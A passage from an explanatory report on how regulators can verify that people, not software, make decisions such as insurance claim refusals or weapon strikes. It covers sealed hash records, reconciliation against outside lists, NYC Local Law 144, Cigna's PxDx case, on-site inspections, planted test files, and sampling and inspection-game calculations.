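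Later, the regulator picks some claims and asks for the full records. No enemy is waiting to exploit the information, so the regulator can improve on the weapons scheme by asking within days, while the doctors may still remember the cases.

Nobody could guess the contents of a video from its hash, but a short claim record may have only a few thousand plausible versions. Someone who got hold of the hash could try each version until one matched and learn whether a patient's claim had failed. The software can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before computing the hash.

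### What a matching hash proves

If the record of the knee claim still matches the hash on the regulator's server, nobody has changed the record since the regulator received the hash. An insurer under investigation therefore can't change a recorded review time from six seconds to ten minutes without breaking the match.

The proof depends on how soon the insurer sends the hash to an outside party. If it sent its hashes once a quarter, it could rewrite some records for nearly three months. If it kept the hashes itself, it could edit a record at any time and compute a new hash. Solozobov's format makes tampering harder by including in each record the hash of the one before, so changing one record breaks the chain. But an insurer that holds the only copy can recompute the whole chain.

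Solozobov also describes a secure log, designed by Schneier and Kelsey in 1999, that protects entries made before an intruder breaks in. It can't stop the intruder from deleting entries or adding false ones afterwards. In a check on delegation, the party that might cheat runs the system from the first day, so there are no earlier entries for the log to protect.

A hash is not evidence that a record was true when the insurer made it. If a clerk logs in as Doctor 37, the software seals the false name as securely as a real one, and it does the same with a record forged before sealing.

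A hash also cannot show that the doctor exercised judgment. Doctor 37 could have opened every document, waited ten minutes and approved the claim out of habit, and the recorded times and clicks would still be accurate. Gubrud and Altmann's video of the operator's hands has the same limit, since it shows that someone pressed the button but not whether that person thought about the target.

The regulator also can't tell from the hashes it holds whether the insurer recorded every decision. If 15,000 refusals went out with no record, every hash on the server could still match.

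### Finding the missing records

A regulator can detect missing records by comparing the number of records with a count from another source. A decision on a claim normally ends in a payment or a refusal letter, and other firms handle both. Suppose the regulator holds 985,000 hashes for the year, while the insurer's bank lists payments on 700,000 claims and its mailing contractor lists refusal letters for another 300,000, a total of 1,000,000 decisions. At least 15,000 decisions then have no record, and under the insurer's limit each counts as a breach.

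Comparing totals isn't enough, because the insurer could invent 15,000 records to make up the difference. The regulator also has to match the lists by claim number. A payment or letter without a record points to an unrecorded decision, and a record without a payment or letter may be invented. Some mismatches will be innocent, such as a claim paid in two parts or a letter that covers several claims, but the insurer should have to explain each one.

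Bank and mailing lists omit claims that the insurer never answered. For a patient waiting for an operation, a long silence can amount to a refusal, and California's SB 1120 forbids software from delaying care as well as denying it. Hospitals know which claims they submitted, so their lists can supply the missing ones. The regulator also needs the complete list before it can pick records at random.

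The EU's trade-reporting regulation already requires something similar. Investment firms must regularly compare their trading records with samples of data from the regulator, and they need procedures for finding trades they failed to report. In the weapons scheme, the weapon's glass box provides the second count, because every shot it detects should match a command from a control station. Inspectors could also compare the number of shots with the ammunition used, which might reveal attacks by weapons without a box.

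Reconciliation works less well when a decision leaves nothing to count. An employer that drops an applicant after a low AI score may never send a letter, and an official who decides not to open an investigation may produce no document.

### How required documents worked in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, on automated hiring tools, shows how a documentation duty can fail. Since July 2023, employers that use certain tools to screen applicants or staff seeking promotion have had to commission a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias, publish the results and notify applicants.

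The law does not forbid employers to delegate hiring to AI. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, so its scope depends on much the same question as a limit on delegation. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this definition if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of people. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law covers its use of the tool.

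*Null Compliance* (2024) describes a search for the required documents by 155 students in autumn 2023. They checked 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job-seeker might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice.

*Null Compliance* explains why those figures can't be read as mass disobedience. An employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool, or might not have heard of the law. It might still be looking for an auditor, or might have kept a completed audit private. Some employers could have posted documents where the students didn't find them, or sent notices by email or post, which the law allows. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply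 to them. The title refers to this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell a missing document from one that was never required.

The documents that employers did publish may have been a flattering selection. The audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups, and a ratio below 0.8 is a customary warning sign of discrimination in the US. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Yet in interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers had reason to decline because a bad result could help someone sue them for discrimination, which might cost more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

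The law did have some effect. One employer told the researchers that, to comply, it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. *Null Compliance* recommends that future laws cover any system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result, and that employers file their audits in one public place. The insurer's limit goes further than the first recommendation by requiring a doctor's decision on every claim, whether or not software was involved, so the insurer can't explain a missing record by saying that the rule didn't apply.

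Clearer scope would not have fixed the city's enforcement. The New York State Comptroller audited it in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", as the law firm DLA Piper recounts in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the responsible department. That department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same 32. The department also had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

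The department missed most of the potential problems in these 32 public documents, even though there were far fewer of them than the insurer's million records. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Where appropriate, it will also interview people and ask for demonstrations of the tools.

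## Inspecting how decisions are made in practice

A decision record contains only what the organisation's own software put into it, so at some point the verifier has to observe in person how people handle cases. The interviews and demonstrations that New York City's department has promised are the start of such an inspection.

### From the process map to the payroll

At the insurer with a million claims a year, inspectors would begin by listing every point at which a person or program can pay, refuse, delay or divert a claim. They could start from the official flow chart, but the staff who maintain the software are more likely to know about shortcuts. The inspectors would mainly look for ways a claim can reach the letter printer without going through a doctor.

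Next the inspectors would follow a dozen or so completed claims from start to finish. They should choose these claims themselves and include some refusals, some urgent cases and some in which the doctor overruled the AI's draft. At each step, the person who handled the claim would show them what was on the screen at the time. If a claim skipped a step, the map is wrong. To find out how often that happens, the inspectors would need a proper sample, because a dozen claims are too few.

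Watching staff at work can expose things that no log records. An inspector sitting beside a doctor would notice, for example, a second screen that shows the AI's draft too early. But people are more careful when someone is watching, so the inspector can compare the morning's work with the same doctor's logs from the previous month. If the doctor took ten minutes per claim during the visit and 40 seconds in October, the October logs are the better guide to how the doctor usually works.

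Inspectors should interview staff without their managers present and ask about specific events, because answers about policy are easier to rehearse. "When did you last overrule the draft, and what happened afterwards?" is a better question than "Are you free to overrule it?" Asking which figures managers track also helps. Former employees may speak more freely than current ones.

The inspectors then compare the written policy with the software's settings. The policy may state that overruling a draft is as easy as accepting it, while the software requires an extra form for every disagreement or lets a doctor approve 50 drafts with one click. Someone could change these settings the day before a visit, so the inspectors also need their change history.

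Finally, they check whether the insurer has enough staff to do the review it describes. Payroll records show how many doctors it employs, but doctors don't spend all their paid hours on claims. If 83 doctors spend a quarter of their time on appeals, training and meetings, the average time available for each of the million claims falls from ten minutes to seven and a half, which is still plausible. The same calculation gives a very different result for the American health insurer Cigna.

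### Cigna's PxDx system

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors were refusing claims without opening patients' files. The journalists had seen internal documents and interviewed former employees.

The system is called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. It was developed by a team with Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna recruited in 2010 to find savings. Before Cigna refused a claim on medical grounds, a nurse would normally screen it and one of the company's doctors, known as medical directors, would review it. The screening and review could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was often cheaper to pay for a minor test than to question the claim.

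Muney's team listed tests and procedures and the illnesses for which Cigna would accept each one. If a claim didn't match the list, the software turned it down and sent it to a medical director, who signed the refusals in batches. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told the journalists, and said that 50 refusals took about ten seconds. Two former Cigna doctors called the system unfair to patients and said the claims they received lacked basic information such as race and gender. Muney confirmed that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

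One of Cigna's PxDx refusals was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, was a doctor and suspected that nobody had looked at his case. The test had found a deficiency, but on appeal a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal against a PxDx refusal, so a regulator who waited for complaints would have heard about very few of these decisions.

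The documents also included a business case for extending the list. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. It added the test to PxDx after its officials estimated that doing so would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal.

Each month, Cigna's medical directors received a scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. Over two months in 2022, the company's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000, and two others refused more than 80,000 and 63,000.

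### Working out the hours

300,000 refusals take 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, or two and a half weeks of work for one doctor. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours. A full-time doctor works about 333 hours in two months, so Cigna would have needed about 75 doctors doing nothing else.

The result doesn't depend on the five-minute standard, which Cigna could call arbitrary for a cheap blood test. Between them, the three doctors with the highest reported totals refused about 264,000 claims and had about 1,000 working hours. Even if they had spent all of that time on PxDx, they would have averaged less than 14 seconds per claim. An inspector could work this out from the payroll and the signatures on the refusal letters, without seeing a scorecard.

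This method also detects when an organisation inflates its review times. Suppose the insurer's logs record a doctor spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 claims in one day. The times add up to 167 hours, so the doctor must have had many files open at once.

### Cigna's defence and the 2025 ruling

Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to give further details. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a later statement in which Cigna said PxDx speeds up payment, uses neither AI nor an algorithm, and does not deny anyone care because the review takes place after treatment. A Cigna spokesperson told Bloomberg Government that the system covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures (*AI, Algorithm-Based Health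 Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*, 2025).

Cigna may well be right that PxDx isn't AI. It is described as a list that a computer checks claims against. A limit that applied only to AI would therefore not cover it, but California's SB 1120 covers other software too.

One could also argue in defence of PxDx that people made the medical decision in advance, when they wrote the list, and the computer merely applied it. Muney described the system as a cheap way to find claims that Cigna already had a right to refuse. The argument seems sound for a rule such as "we pay for one eye test a year", because nothing about the patient could change the answer. Medical necessity is different because it can depend, as it did for van Terheyden, on details in a file that the people who wrote the list never saw.

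Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because medical directors used the PxDx algorithm. Judge Dale Drozd rejected the argument in March 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that Cigna's reading of the plans, which let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", conflicted with their plain language and was an abuse of discretion.

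The ruling is useful to anyone drafting a limit on delegation because, under it, a requirement that a particular person decide means that person must exercise the judgment, not just sign the decision. But it interprets the wording of particular health plans. Drozd also made it at a stage when judges assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so it doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did.

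The same order shows how hard it is for outsiders to prove delegation. Three of the six plaintiffs could not pursue their complaints about PxDx because they had no evidence that Cigna had used it on their claims. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx refusal produces a special letter and that no such letters existed for these three. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna often hid its use of the system, but they had no evidence to contradict the officer. The insurer's limit would have required the company to prove that a doctor decided each claim, so the missing evidence would have counted against the company instead.

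Cigna (2025) denied in its formal answer that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. One of the three remaining plaintiffs left the case in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month, the two sides told the court in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. They proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to apply to represent other patients as a class. The court has set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut, and the two cases are sharing witnesses.

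### What regulators had checked

Connecticut's insurance regulator had examined a Cigna company's reviews of medical claims less than a year before the journalists published their story. According to the Connecticut Insurance Department's *Market Conduct Report of CIGNA Health Management, Inc* (2022), examiners read 182 files from late 2020 at the department's own offices. They found four late refusals and a few faults in the letters, and Cigna paid an $8,500 fine. The examiners came across PxDx by name, but commented only that Cigna should move a paragraph containing a web link in its "PXDX-15" letters to avoid confusing readers.

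It isn't clear how many of the 182 files were PxDx refusals. The findings concern deadlines, the wording of letters and access to the medical criteria. A refusal that a doctor signed in one second can meet the requirements on all three. The examiners would have come much closer to finding the problem if they had asked how many such letters each doctor signed per month.

The story prompted other authorities to ask similar questions. ProPublica reported in May 2023 that a committee of the US House of Representatives had asked Cigna for the number of PxDx refusals by each medical director, the share that Cigna overturned on appeal, and its internal memos on whether the process was legal. One former executive had told the journalists that some colleagues saw a "legal gray zone" but that Cigna's lawyers approved the idea. Several state regulators promised to look more closely, and two bodies that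 accredit health insurers opened investigations.

More recent examinations of Cigna were still done off-site. The Delaware Department of Insurance's *Market Conduct Examination Report* (2025) cites Cigna four times for failing to make documents available. In Maine, Mayette, Rampulla and Whalen (2026) worked entirely off-site for their *Examination Report of Cigna Health & Life Insurance Company*. They tested 478 requests for approval before treatment and 109 appeals, read Cigna's written procedures and sent 37 further requests for information.

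The Maine examiners found that Cigna had answered 61 of 299 non-urgent requests too late. Cigna accepted all but three of these findings and attributed the delays to a staff shortage. An inspector checking a delegation limit should follow up on that explanation, because a department with too few doctors may also keep up by reviewing each case less carefully, which a test of deadlines would not detect.

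Off-site work can succeed when a regulator knows which practice to look for. Maryland's regulator fined Cigna $80,000 for automatically paying doctors at a lower rate than they had billed, according to ADA News' *Maryland orders Cigna to stop automatic downcoding, issues $80,000 fine*. The regulator had looked for the practice at the state's five largest health insurers and found it only at Cigna, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Maryland orders Cigna to halt underpaying doctors or give cause* reports. By contrast, outsiders learned that PxDx was something to look for only through employees and documents from inside the company.

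### Speed and scale in drone warfare

Inspectors who can't enter a site may still be able to measure how fast decisions are made there. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) applies this idea to drones, proposing that weapons be judged by how they behave in combat, because an autonomous drone can look identical to a remotely operated one and the difference may be a single software setting. Suitable sensors might detect drones responding to events far faster than people can. If hundreds of drones attack together, each is unlikely to have its own operator, and people would struggle to coordinate so many at once.

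Gubrud and Altmann's scheme looks for similar signs, but it depends on a state fitting its weapons with recording devices. Kallenborn's approach needs no cooperation from the state that owns the drones. Investigators could also collect drones that have crashed. A drone with no means of receiving remote commands almost certainly acted alone. If it has no specialised AI chip, it probably couldn't act alone.

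Kallenborn acknowledges that a large group of drones may only be following preprogrammed GPS routes, which few arms-control advocates object to. Drones that adapt to what happens around them are stronger evidence of autonomy. Military drones may also encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and investigators know less about their components than about those of commercial models. Kallenborn expects the method to deter the most flagrant violations, but not every violation.

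A reaction in a twentieth of a second rules out a human decision, but a reaction after ten seconds doesn't prove that there was one, because software can be programmed to wait. Such delays would make autonomous weapons less attractive to an army, since speed is a large part of their appeal. But an insurer loses almost nothing by holding each refusal for ten minutes before sending it. Slow decisions in a claims office are therefore weak evidence of careful review, and the inspector needs to test the judgment itself.

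### Planting errors

Airports have long tested baggage screeners by planting things for them to find, much as the insurer's limit lets the regulator test doctors. Software known as threat image projection adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener responds as if the weapon were real and then learns that it was a test. Supervisors can see what share of the false weapons each screener catches.

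Research suggests that rare errors are particularly easy to miss. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for target objects in simulated baggage screening. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reading a medical file differs from searching a picture, so these figures may not apply to medical files. But if 1% of the insurer's drafts are wrong, its doctors are also looking for something rare, and even conscientious ones could fail a strict test.

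The same finding is a reason not to plant too many files. If errors become common, doctors become more alert, and their score overstates how well they normally perform. The insurer handles 250,000 claims a quarter, of which about 2,500 have faulty drafts. Adding 1,000 test files raises the share of faulty drafts only from 1% to about 1.4%.

To make a test file, the regulator could take an old claim that several outside doctors agree on, change the patient's details and write a new AI draft with one mistake. Some mistakes should be obvious to anyone who opens the file, such as discussing the left knee when the surgeon's letter concerns the right. A doctor who misses several of those probably isn't reading the files. Subtler mistakes, such as leaving out the scan that shows a complete tear, test how well the doctor reads. The regulator should also plant some files with correct drafts, because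 a doctor who overruled everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

To plant test files, the regulator needs a technician on the inside to put them in the queue and stop the system from sending letters or payments to the fictitious patients. The technician could warn the doctors, so the regulator should tell as few people as possible and have them agree in writing to keep the test secret. The regulator also has to exclude the test files when it matches decision records against letters and payments.

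This test is much harder to use with weapons. Feeding false targets to an operator who controls live weapons could kill someone, so the armed force would have to run the test on a simulator, where operators know that nothing is at stake. One state is also unlikely to let another insert files into its targeting software.

### Switching the AI off for a day

If people really make the decisions, they should be able to continue when the AI stops. The insurer receives about 4,000 claims per working day, and its 83 doctors can decide 3,984 at 48 each. They already make their provisional decisions without any drafts, so switching the model off should hardly slow them down. In an office where one clerk clicks through the whole caseload, the clerk could properly review only 48 claims a day, leaving about 3,950 unreviewed.

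Asked about having doctors review each refusal individually, Muney called it an "administrative hassle" that would mean hiring many more medical directors, in effect predicting how Cigna would do on this test.

Inspectors can also compare the decisions made with and without AI. Suppose the insurer normally refuses 30% of claims, but only 20% on the day without AI. Either the drafts had been pushing doctors towards refusal, or the doctors were missing valid grounds for refusal that the model usually flags. The inspectors would need to reread some of the claims to find out which. If the rate stays at 30%, the doctors may be independent of the model, or they may have worked with it for so long that they now follow the same patterns without it.

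On a day without AI, some patients may wait longer and some doctors may make mistakes that the model would have caught, so urgent claims should keep their usual support. An insurer that knows the date can also bring in extra doctors, which would skew the result. The regulator could avoid both problems by withholding the AI's draft from a random 2% of claims year-round. This wouldn't show whether the office can cope without AI, but it would give a steady comparison between decisions made with and without it. An army is unlikely to accept either test during a war, although it could try the full withdrawal in an exercise.

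### Announced and unannounced visits

An announced visit gives the inspectors access to the people and documents they need, including the software administrator, the payroll records and someone who can explain the settings. But the insurer will also be on its best behaviour, so the inspectors may not see how fast its staff normally work. Notice is less of a problem for the staffing check, because the insurer can't easily hire 60 doctors or rewrite a year of contracts in a fortnight. If the office fails even after a fortnight's preparation, the inspectors can be fairly confident that it fails on other days too.

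An unannounced visit is better for seeing an ordinary morning, including how many files are open, whether the AI's draft is already on the screen, and whether the doctors on the list are at work. But the person who understands the system may be on holiday. Many claims doctors may also work from home, in which case an office visit would miss them. The inspectors could instead ask a few doctors, chosen that morning, to share their screens within the hour.

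The two kinds of visit work best together, because the insurer's reaction to the announcement is evidence. Suppose the typical review takes 40 seconds in the weeks before the regulator's letter arrives, eight minutes from then until the inspectors leave, and 40 seconds again afterward. The logs from before the letter and after the visit are then a better record of how the office decides claims than what the inspectors saw. An insurer that expected this comparison could falsify the logs all year, and the inspectors would then have to rely on the payroll, the planted errors and what the doctors tell them.

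## Sampling decisions: how many to check and what a clean sample shows

Re-examining all of the insurer's million claims at 20 minutes each would take about 333,000 hours, twice as long as the doctors spend deciding them, so the regulator will have to check a sample. The right sample size depends mainly on how rare a violation the regulator wants to catch and how often its inspectors recognise a violation when they examine one.

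### How many checks it takes

Suppose that in 1% of the claims, or 10,000 a year, the doctor only clicked on the AI's draft. If an inspector picks one claim at random, there is a 99% chance that a doctor really decided it. The chance that this is true of two random claims is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, and for n claims it is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times. In general, if a share p of decisions breaks the rule, the chance that n random checks all miss the violations is

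(1 − p)^n

This assumes, for now, that inspectors recognise every violation they look at. Verifiers often aim for 95% confidence, which means accepting a 5% chance of missing everything. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The regulator needs 299 checks to catch violations if p = 1%, and 2,995 if p = 0.1% (1,000 claims a year). Dividing 3 by p gives a good estimate of the sample size because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. At 20 minutes per file, the smaller sample takes about 100 hours and the larger one about 1,000.

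If all 299 files are clean, the insurer may still have broken the rule many times. The regulator has learned only that a clean sample would have been unlikely if 1% or more of the claims were violations. An insurer with 5,000 violations a year would pass the same test 22% of the time. A clean sample also doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the insurer complies, because that chance depends on how likely it was to break the rule in the first place. Vets have the same difficulty when they certify that a herd is free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* points out that absolute proof would require a perfect test on every animal.

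### Why the size of the caseload hardly matters

The total number of claims doesn't appear in the formula. Taking 299 claims out of a million barely changes the mix of those that remain, so every check has practically the same chance of finding a violation. In a small pile, each clean claim set aside noticeably raises the chance of finding a violation in the next one, so fewer checks are enough.

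The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, uses an approximation that takes the total into account. Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, give a version that rearranges to

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the total number of items, D is the number of bad items the inspectors want to be able to catch, β is the chance they accept of missing all D, and n is the number of items to check. If inspectors check n items, they miss any particular bad item with probability 1 − n/N, and they miss all D with probability roughly (1 − n/N)^D. Setting that equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. Krieger and Burr, two IAEA statisticians, found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing* that the exact calculation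 saves at most three checks.

The table applies the approximation to organisations of different sizes, with violations in 1% of decisions and a 5% chance of missing them all.

| Decisions (N) | Violations (D) | Checks needed (n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 259 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 296 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 300 |

This makes checking a greater burden for small organisations than for large ones, relative to their size. An insurer with 1,000 claims would have to open a quarter of its files to give the same confidence as the insurer with a million.

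The regulator also needs a full-sized sample for each group it wants to draw a separate conclusion about. Each of the insurer's 83 doctors decides about 12,000 claims a year, so the regulator would need to check 296 claims per doctor, or about 24,600 in all, to draw a conclusion about every one. A single sample of 299 contains only three or four claims from each doctor.

### Violations that look like compliance

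A rubber-stamped file can look just like a properly decided one. Suppose that inspectors recognise only 30% of such violations. Each random check then exposes a violation with probability 0.3 × p instead of p. If r stands for the recognition rate, the formula becomes

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − rp)

The number of checks rises from 299 to 998. Vets make the same kind of correction because tests for disease miss some infected animals. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* lists formulas for detecting a disease in a population, all of which allow for imperfect tests.

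| Recognition rate (r) | Checks to catch violations in 1% of claims | Checks to catch violations in 0.1% of claims |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 2,995 |
| 30% | 998 | 9,985 |
| 10% | 2,995 | about 30,000 |
| 1% | about 30,000 | about 300,000 |
| 0% | no number is enough | no number is enough |

Eventually the regulator runs out of claims to check. If inspectors have less than about a 0.03% chance of recognising each violation, they have more than a 5% chance of missing all 10,000 violations even if they check all million claims. If they can't recognise violations at all, an insurer that rubber-stamped every claim would always pass.

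Improving each check is therefore often more useful than adding more checks. If the recognition rate rises from 10% to 30%, the regulator needs to read about 2,000 fewer files. Lu and colleagues describe how nuclear inspectors combine the two approaches, taking a quick measurement on a large sample and using more accurate instruments on smaller ones. The insurer's regulator could use software to scan all million records for very short reviews and repeated wording. Inspectors could read 998 of the files, and outside doctors could decide 50 of those afresh and interview the doctors who handled them.

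The 30% is only an assumption, but the regulator could estimate the real rate. It could ask volunteer doctors to decide some old claims properly and click through 50 others while pretending to review them. Its inspectors would then try to pick out the 50. If they find 15, the best estimate is 30%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 44%. A cautious regulator would assume 19% and check about 1,600 claims. Even 19% may be too high, since doctors who rubber-stamp every day have had more practice at hiding it than volunteers.

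Inspectors can also wrongly flag claims that were decided properly. If they do this for 2% of such claims, a sample of 299 from an insurer with no violations will produce about six suspected violations. The regulator should therefore follow up each one, for instance by interviewing the doctor, before counting it as a breach.

### How auditors choose what to check

Financial auditors have sampled transactions for decades. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, and its standard on sampling is *AS 2315*. An auditor who tests whether staff follow a procedure first sets a tolerable rate of deviations. In the standard's example, if that rate is 5% and a sample of 60 items contains no deviations, the auditor may conclude that the true rate is acceptably unlikely to be above 5%. The formula above gives a similar sample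 size, 59.

A tolerable rate of 5% would let the insurer's doctors rubber-stamp 50,000 claims a year, so the regulator would want a much lower one. Even examining every item wouldn't help if the auditor failed to recognise a misstatement in a document, which the standard warns can happen. The standard also generally rules out sampling for controls that leave no documentary evidence. A doctor's judgment would leave none if the insurer's limit didn't require the doctor to record a provisional decision and a reason.

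Auditors examine an item individually if missing an error in it would be unacceptable. They can then sort the rest into groups of similar items and sample each group, which may reduce the total number of checks. The insurer's regulator might read every refusal of life-saving treatment and sample the other claims by type of decision, doctor or contractor.

Knowing where violations are likely can save a lot of work. Suppose all 10,000 violations are among the insurer's 300,000 refusals, where they make up 3.3%. The regulator would then need to check only 89 refusals, assuming inspectors recognise every violation. But if it checked only refusals, doctors could rubber-stamp approvals without being caught. It should keep some random checks across the whole caseload, which would also show whether its guess about the refusals was right.

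When a sample contains violations, the auditor uses them to estimate the total. Six confirmed violations in 299 random claims would suggest about 20,000 in the year, although the true number could plausibly be between 10,000 and 40,000. Auditors also consider the cause. Under the PCAOB's standard, finding fraud ordinarily calls for a wider rethink than finding an error. A manager deliberately routing one claim around the doctors may be more worrying than tired doctors skimming several.

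### Who draws the sample, and from what list

The regulator must pick the claims at random itself, after the insurer has sealed the records with hashes. If the insurer chose, it could hand over its best files. If doctors knew in advance that the regulator would check every claim number ending in 07, they could read those claims carefully and click through the rest. Drawing about 19 claims a week, instead of 998 at the end of the year, would cover the whole year while doctors still remember the claims.

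Nuclear inspectors use a similar sequence at plants that make reactor fuel. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the plant's operator submits data about its operations to a "mailbox" in near real time, and inspectors arrive on random dates at short notice. The operator therefore commits to an account of its operations before it knows when inspectors will check it.

Sometimes the insurer won't be able to produce a file the regulator has picked. The insurer's limit already treats a claim without proof as a breach, and under the PCAOB's standard, auditors ordinarily do much the same with items they can't check. Without such a rule, an insurer could improve its results by losing its worst files.

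These methods work only if every decision has a chance of being selected, so the list from which the regulator draws, called the sampling frame, must be complete. According to the PCAOB's standard, an auditor can't find omitted items by sampling recorded ones. To look for sales that a company left out of its books, for example, the auditor could sample its shipping documents instead.

In the earlier example of 15,000 unrecorded refusals, the regulator would draw its sample from the other 985,000 decisions. A clean sample of 299 supports a conclusion about those records only. If all 15,000 missing decisions broke the rule, violations could make up nearly 2.5% of the total while the regulator believed the rate was below 1%. Even checking all 985,000 records wouldn't reveal the violations among the missing decisions. An insurer that wants to hide violations will leave those decisions out, so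 the regulator can't assume that the missing ones resemble the rest. It has to match the records against the outside lists before sampling.

### Rare and grave decisions

Sampling suits the insurer because the insurer makes many similar decisions and the regulator can tolerate missing a few violations. Suppose instead that an armed force carries out 40 remote strikes in a year and lets software decide one of them. With N = 40 and D = 1, the IAEA's formula gives a sample of 38. Inspectors would have to examine 95% of the strikes to have a 95% chance of finding the violation, so they might as well examine all 40.

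Having more strikes to sample from helps inspectors only if the number of violations grows too. If software decided five out of 5,000 strikes, inspectors would still have to examine about 2,250. Under Gubrud and Altmann's scheme for weapons, inspectors ask for the records of randomly chosen attacks. The scheme would therefore be much better at catching an army that routinely lets software fire than one that does so a few times in a crisis.

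Nuclear inspectors adjust for this by working out D from the harm they want to prevent. They start with an amount of material that matters and ask how many items a state would have to tamper with to obtain it. If the state would have to take a little from each of 100 containers, a modest sample is likely to include one of them, but if one container holds enough, the inspectors have to check nearly every container.

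When a decision can't be reversed, as with a military strike, the verifier should examine every case and try to stop violations before they happen. An insurer, by contrast, can reopen a refusal after an inspector finds it.

### When cheating stops paying

The regulator would prefer that the insurer not cheat in the first place. Game theorists study this problem with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may gain by breaking a rule. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, begins with passengers on Munich's public transport. Someone who travels without a ticket saves the fare but risks a fine. A passenger who cares only about money will buy a ticket if

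probability of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, inspectors would need to check more than one trip in 20.

Suppose a doctor costs the insurer $250,000 a year. Letting the AI decide 1% of the claims saves 1,667 hours of review, worth about $208,000. The penalty needed to outweigh this gain depends on how likely the regulator is to find a violation.

| Checks | Recognition rate | Chance of finding a violation | Penalty needed |
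|---|---|---|---|
| 998 | 30% | 95% | $219,000 |
| 299 | 30% | 59% | $351,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 3% | $7.1 million |

A large penalty can partly make up for weak detection, but a trivial one won't deter violations even if detection is certain. A fine like the $8,500 Cigna paid in Connecticut would be a small business expense here. The calculation also assumes that the insurer acts as a single person. In practice, a doctor may click to get home earlier, or a manager may cut review times to earn a bonus, while the company pays the fine. Fining the accountable manager might therefore deter more than fining the company the same amount.

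Avenhaus's model of arms control assumes that a state caught cheating loses its gain. The state then complies if the probability of detection is greater than d/(b + d), where d is its gain from undetected cheating and b is the harm it suffers from sanctions if caught. If d and b are equal, the probability has to exceed 50%. If d is ten times b, it has to exceed 91%. False accusations raise the threshold further, because a state that expects punishment even when it complies has less to lose by cheating.

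Officials have complained that such models assume states will cheat on treaties they have ratified. Avenhaus replies that analysts have to work out what a state could gain by cheating to show that compliance is its best choice. The stronger objection is that nobody knows d. An insurer's savings on doctors are fairly easy to estimate, but a foreign army's benefit from faster weapons is not.

*Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) explains that an inspector can gain by announcing a strategy and committing to it. The regulator should therefore publish the number of checks and the penalties, but not which claims it will pick. In 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that fines covered only about half of what the ticket inspectors cost. Avenhaus suggests that one reason was that habitual fare-dodgers often recognised the inspectors before any checks began. Avenhaus also reports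 that inspectors should put more effort into groups of cases where cheating is more profitable, and should expect more violations there.

### An experiment with Indonesian roads

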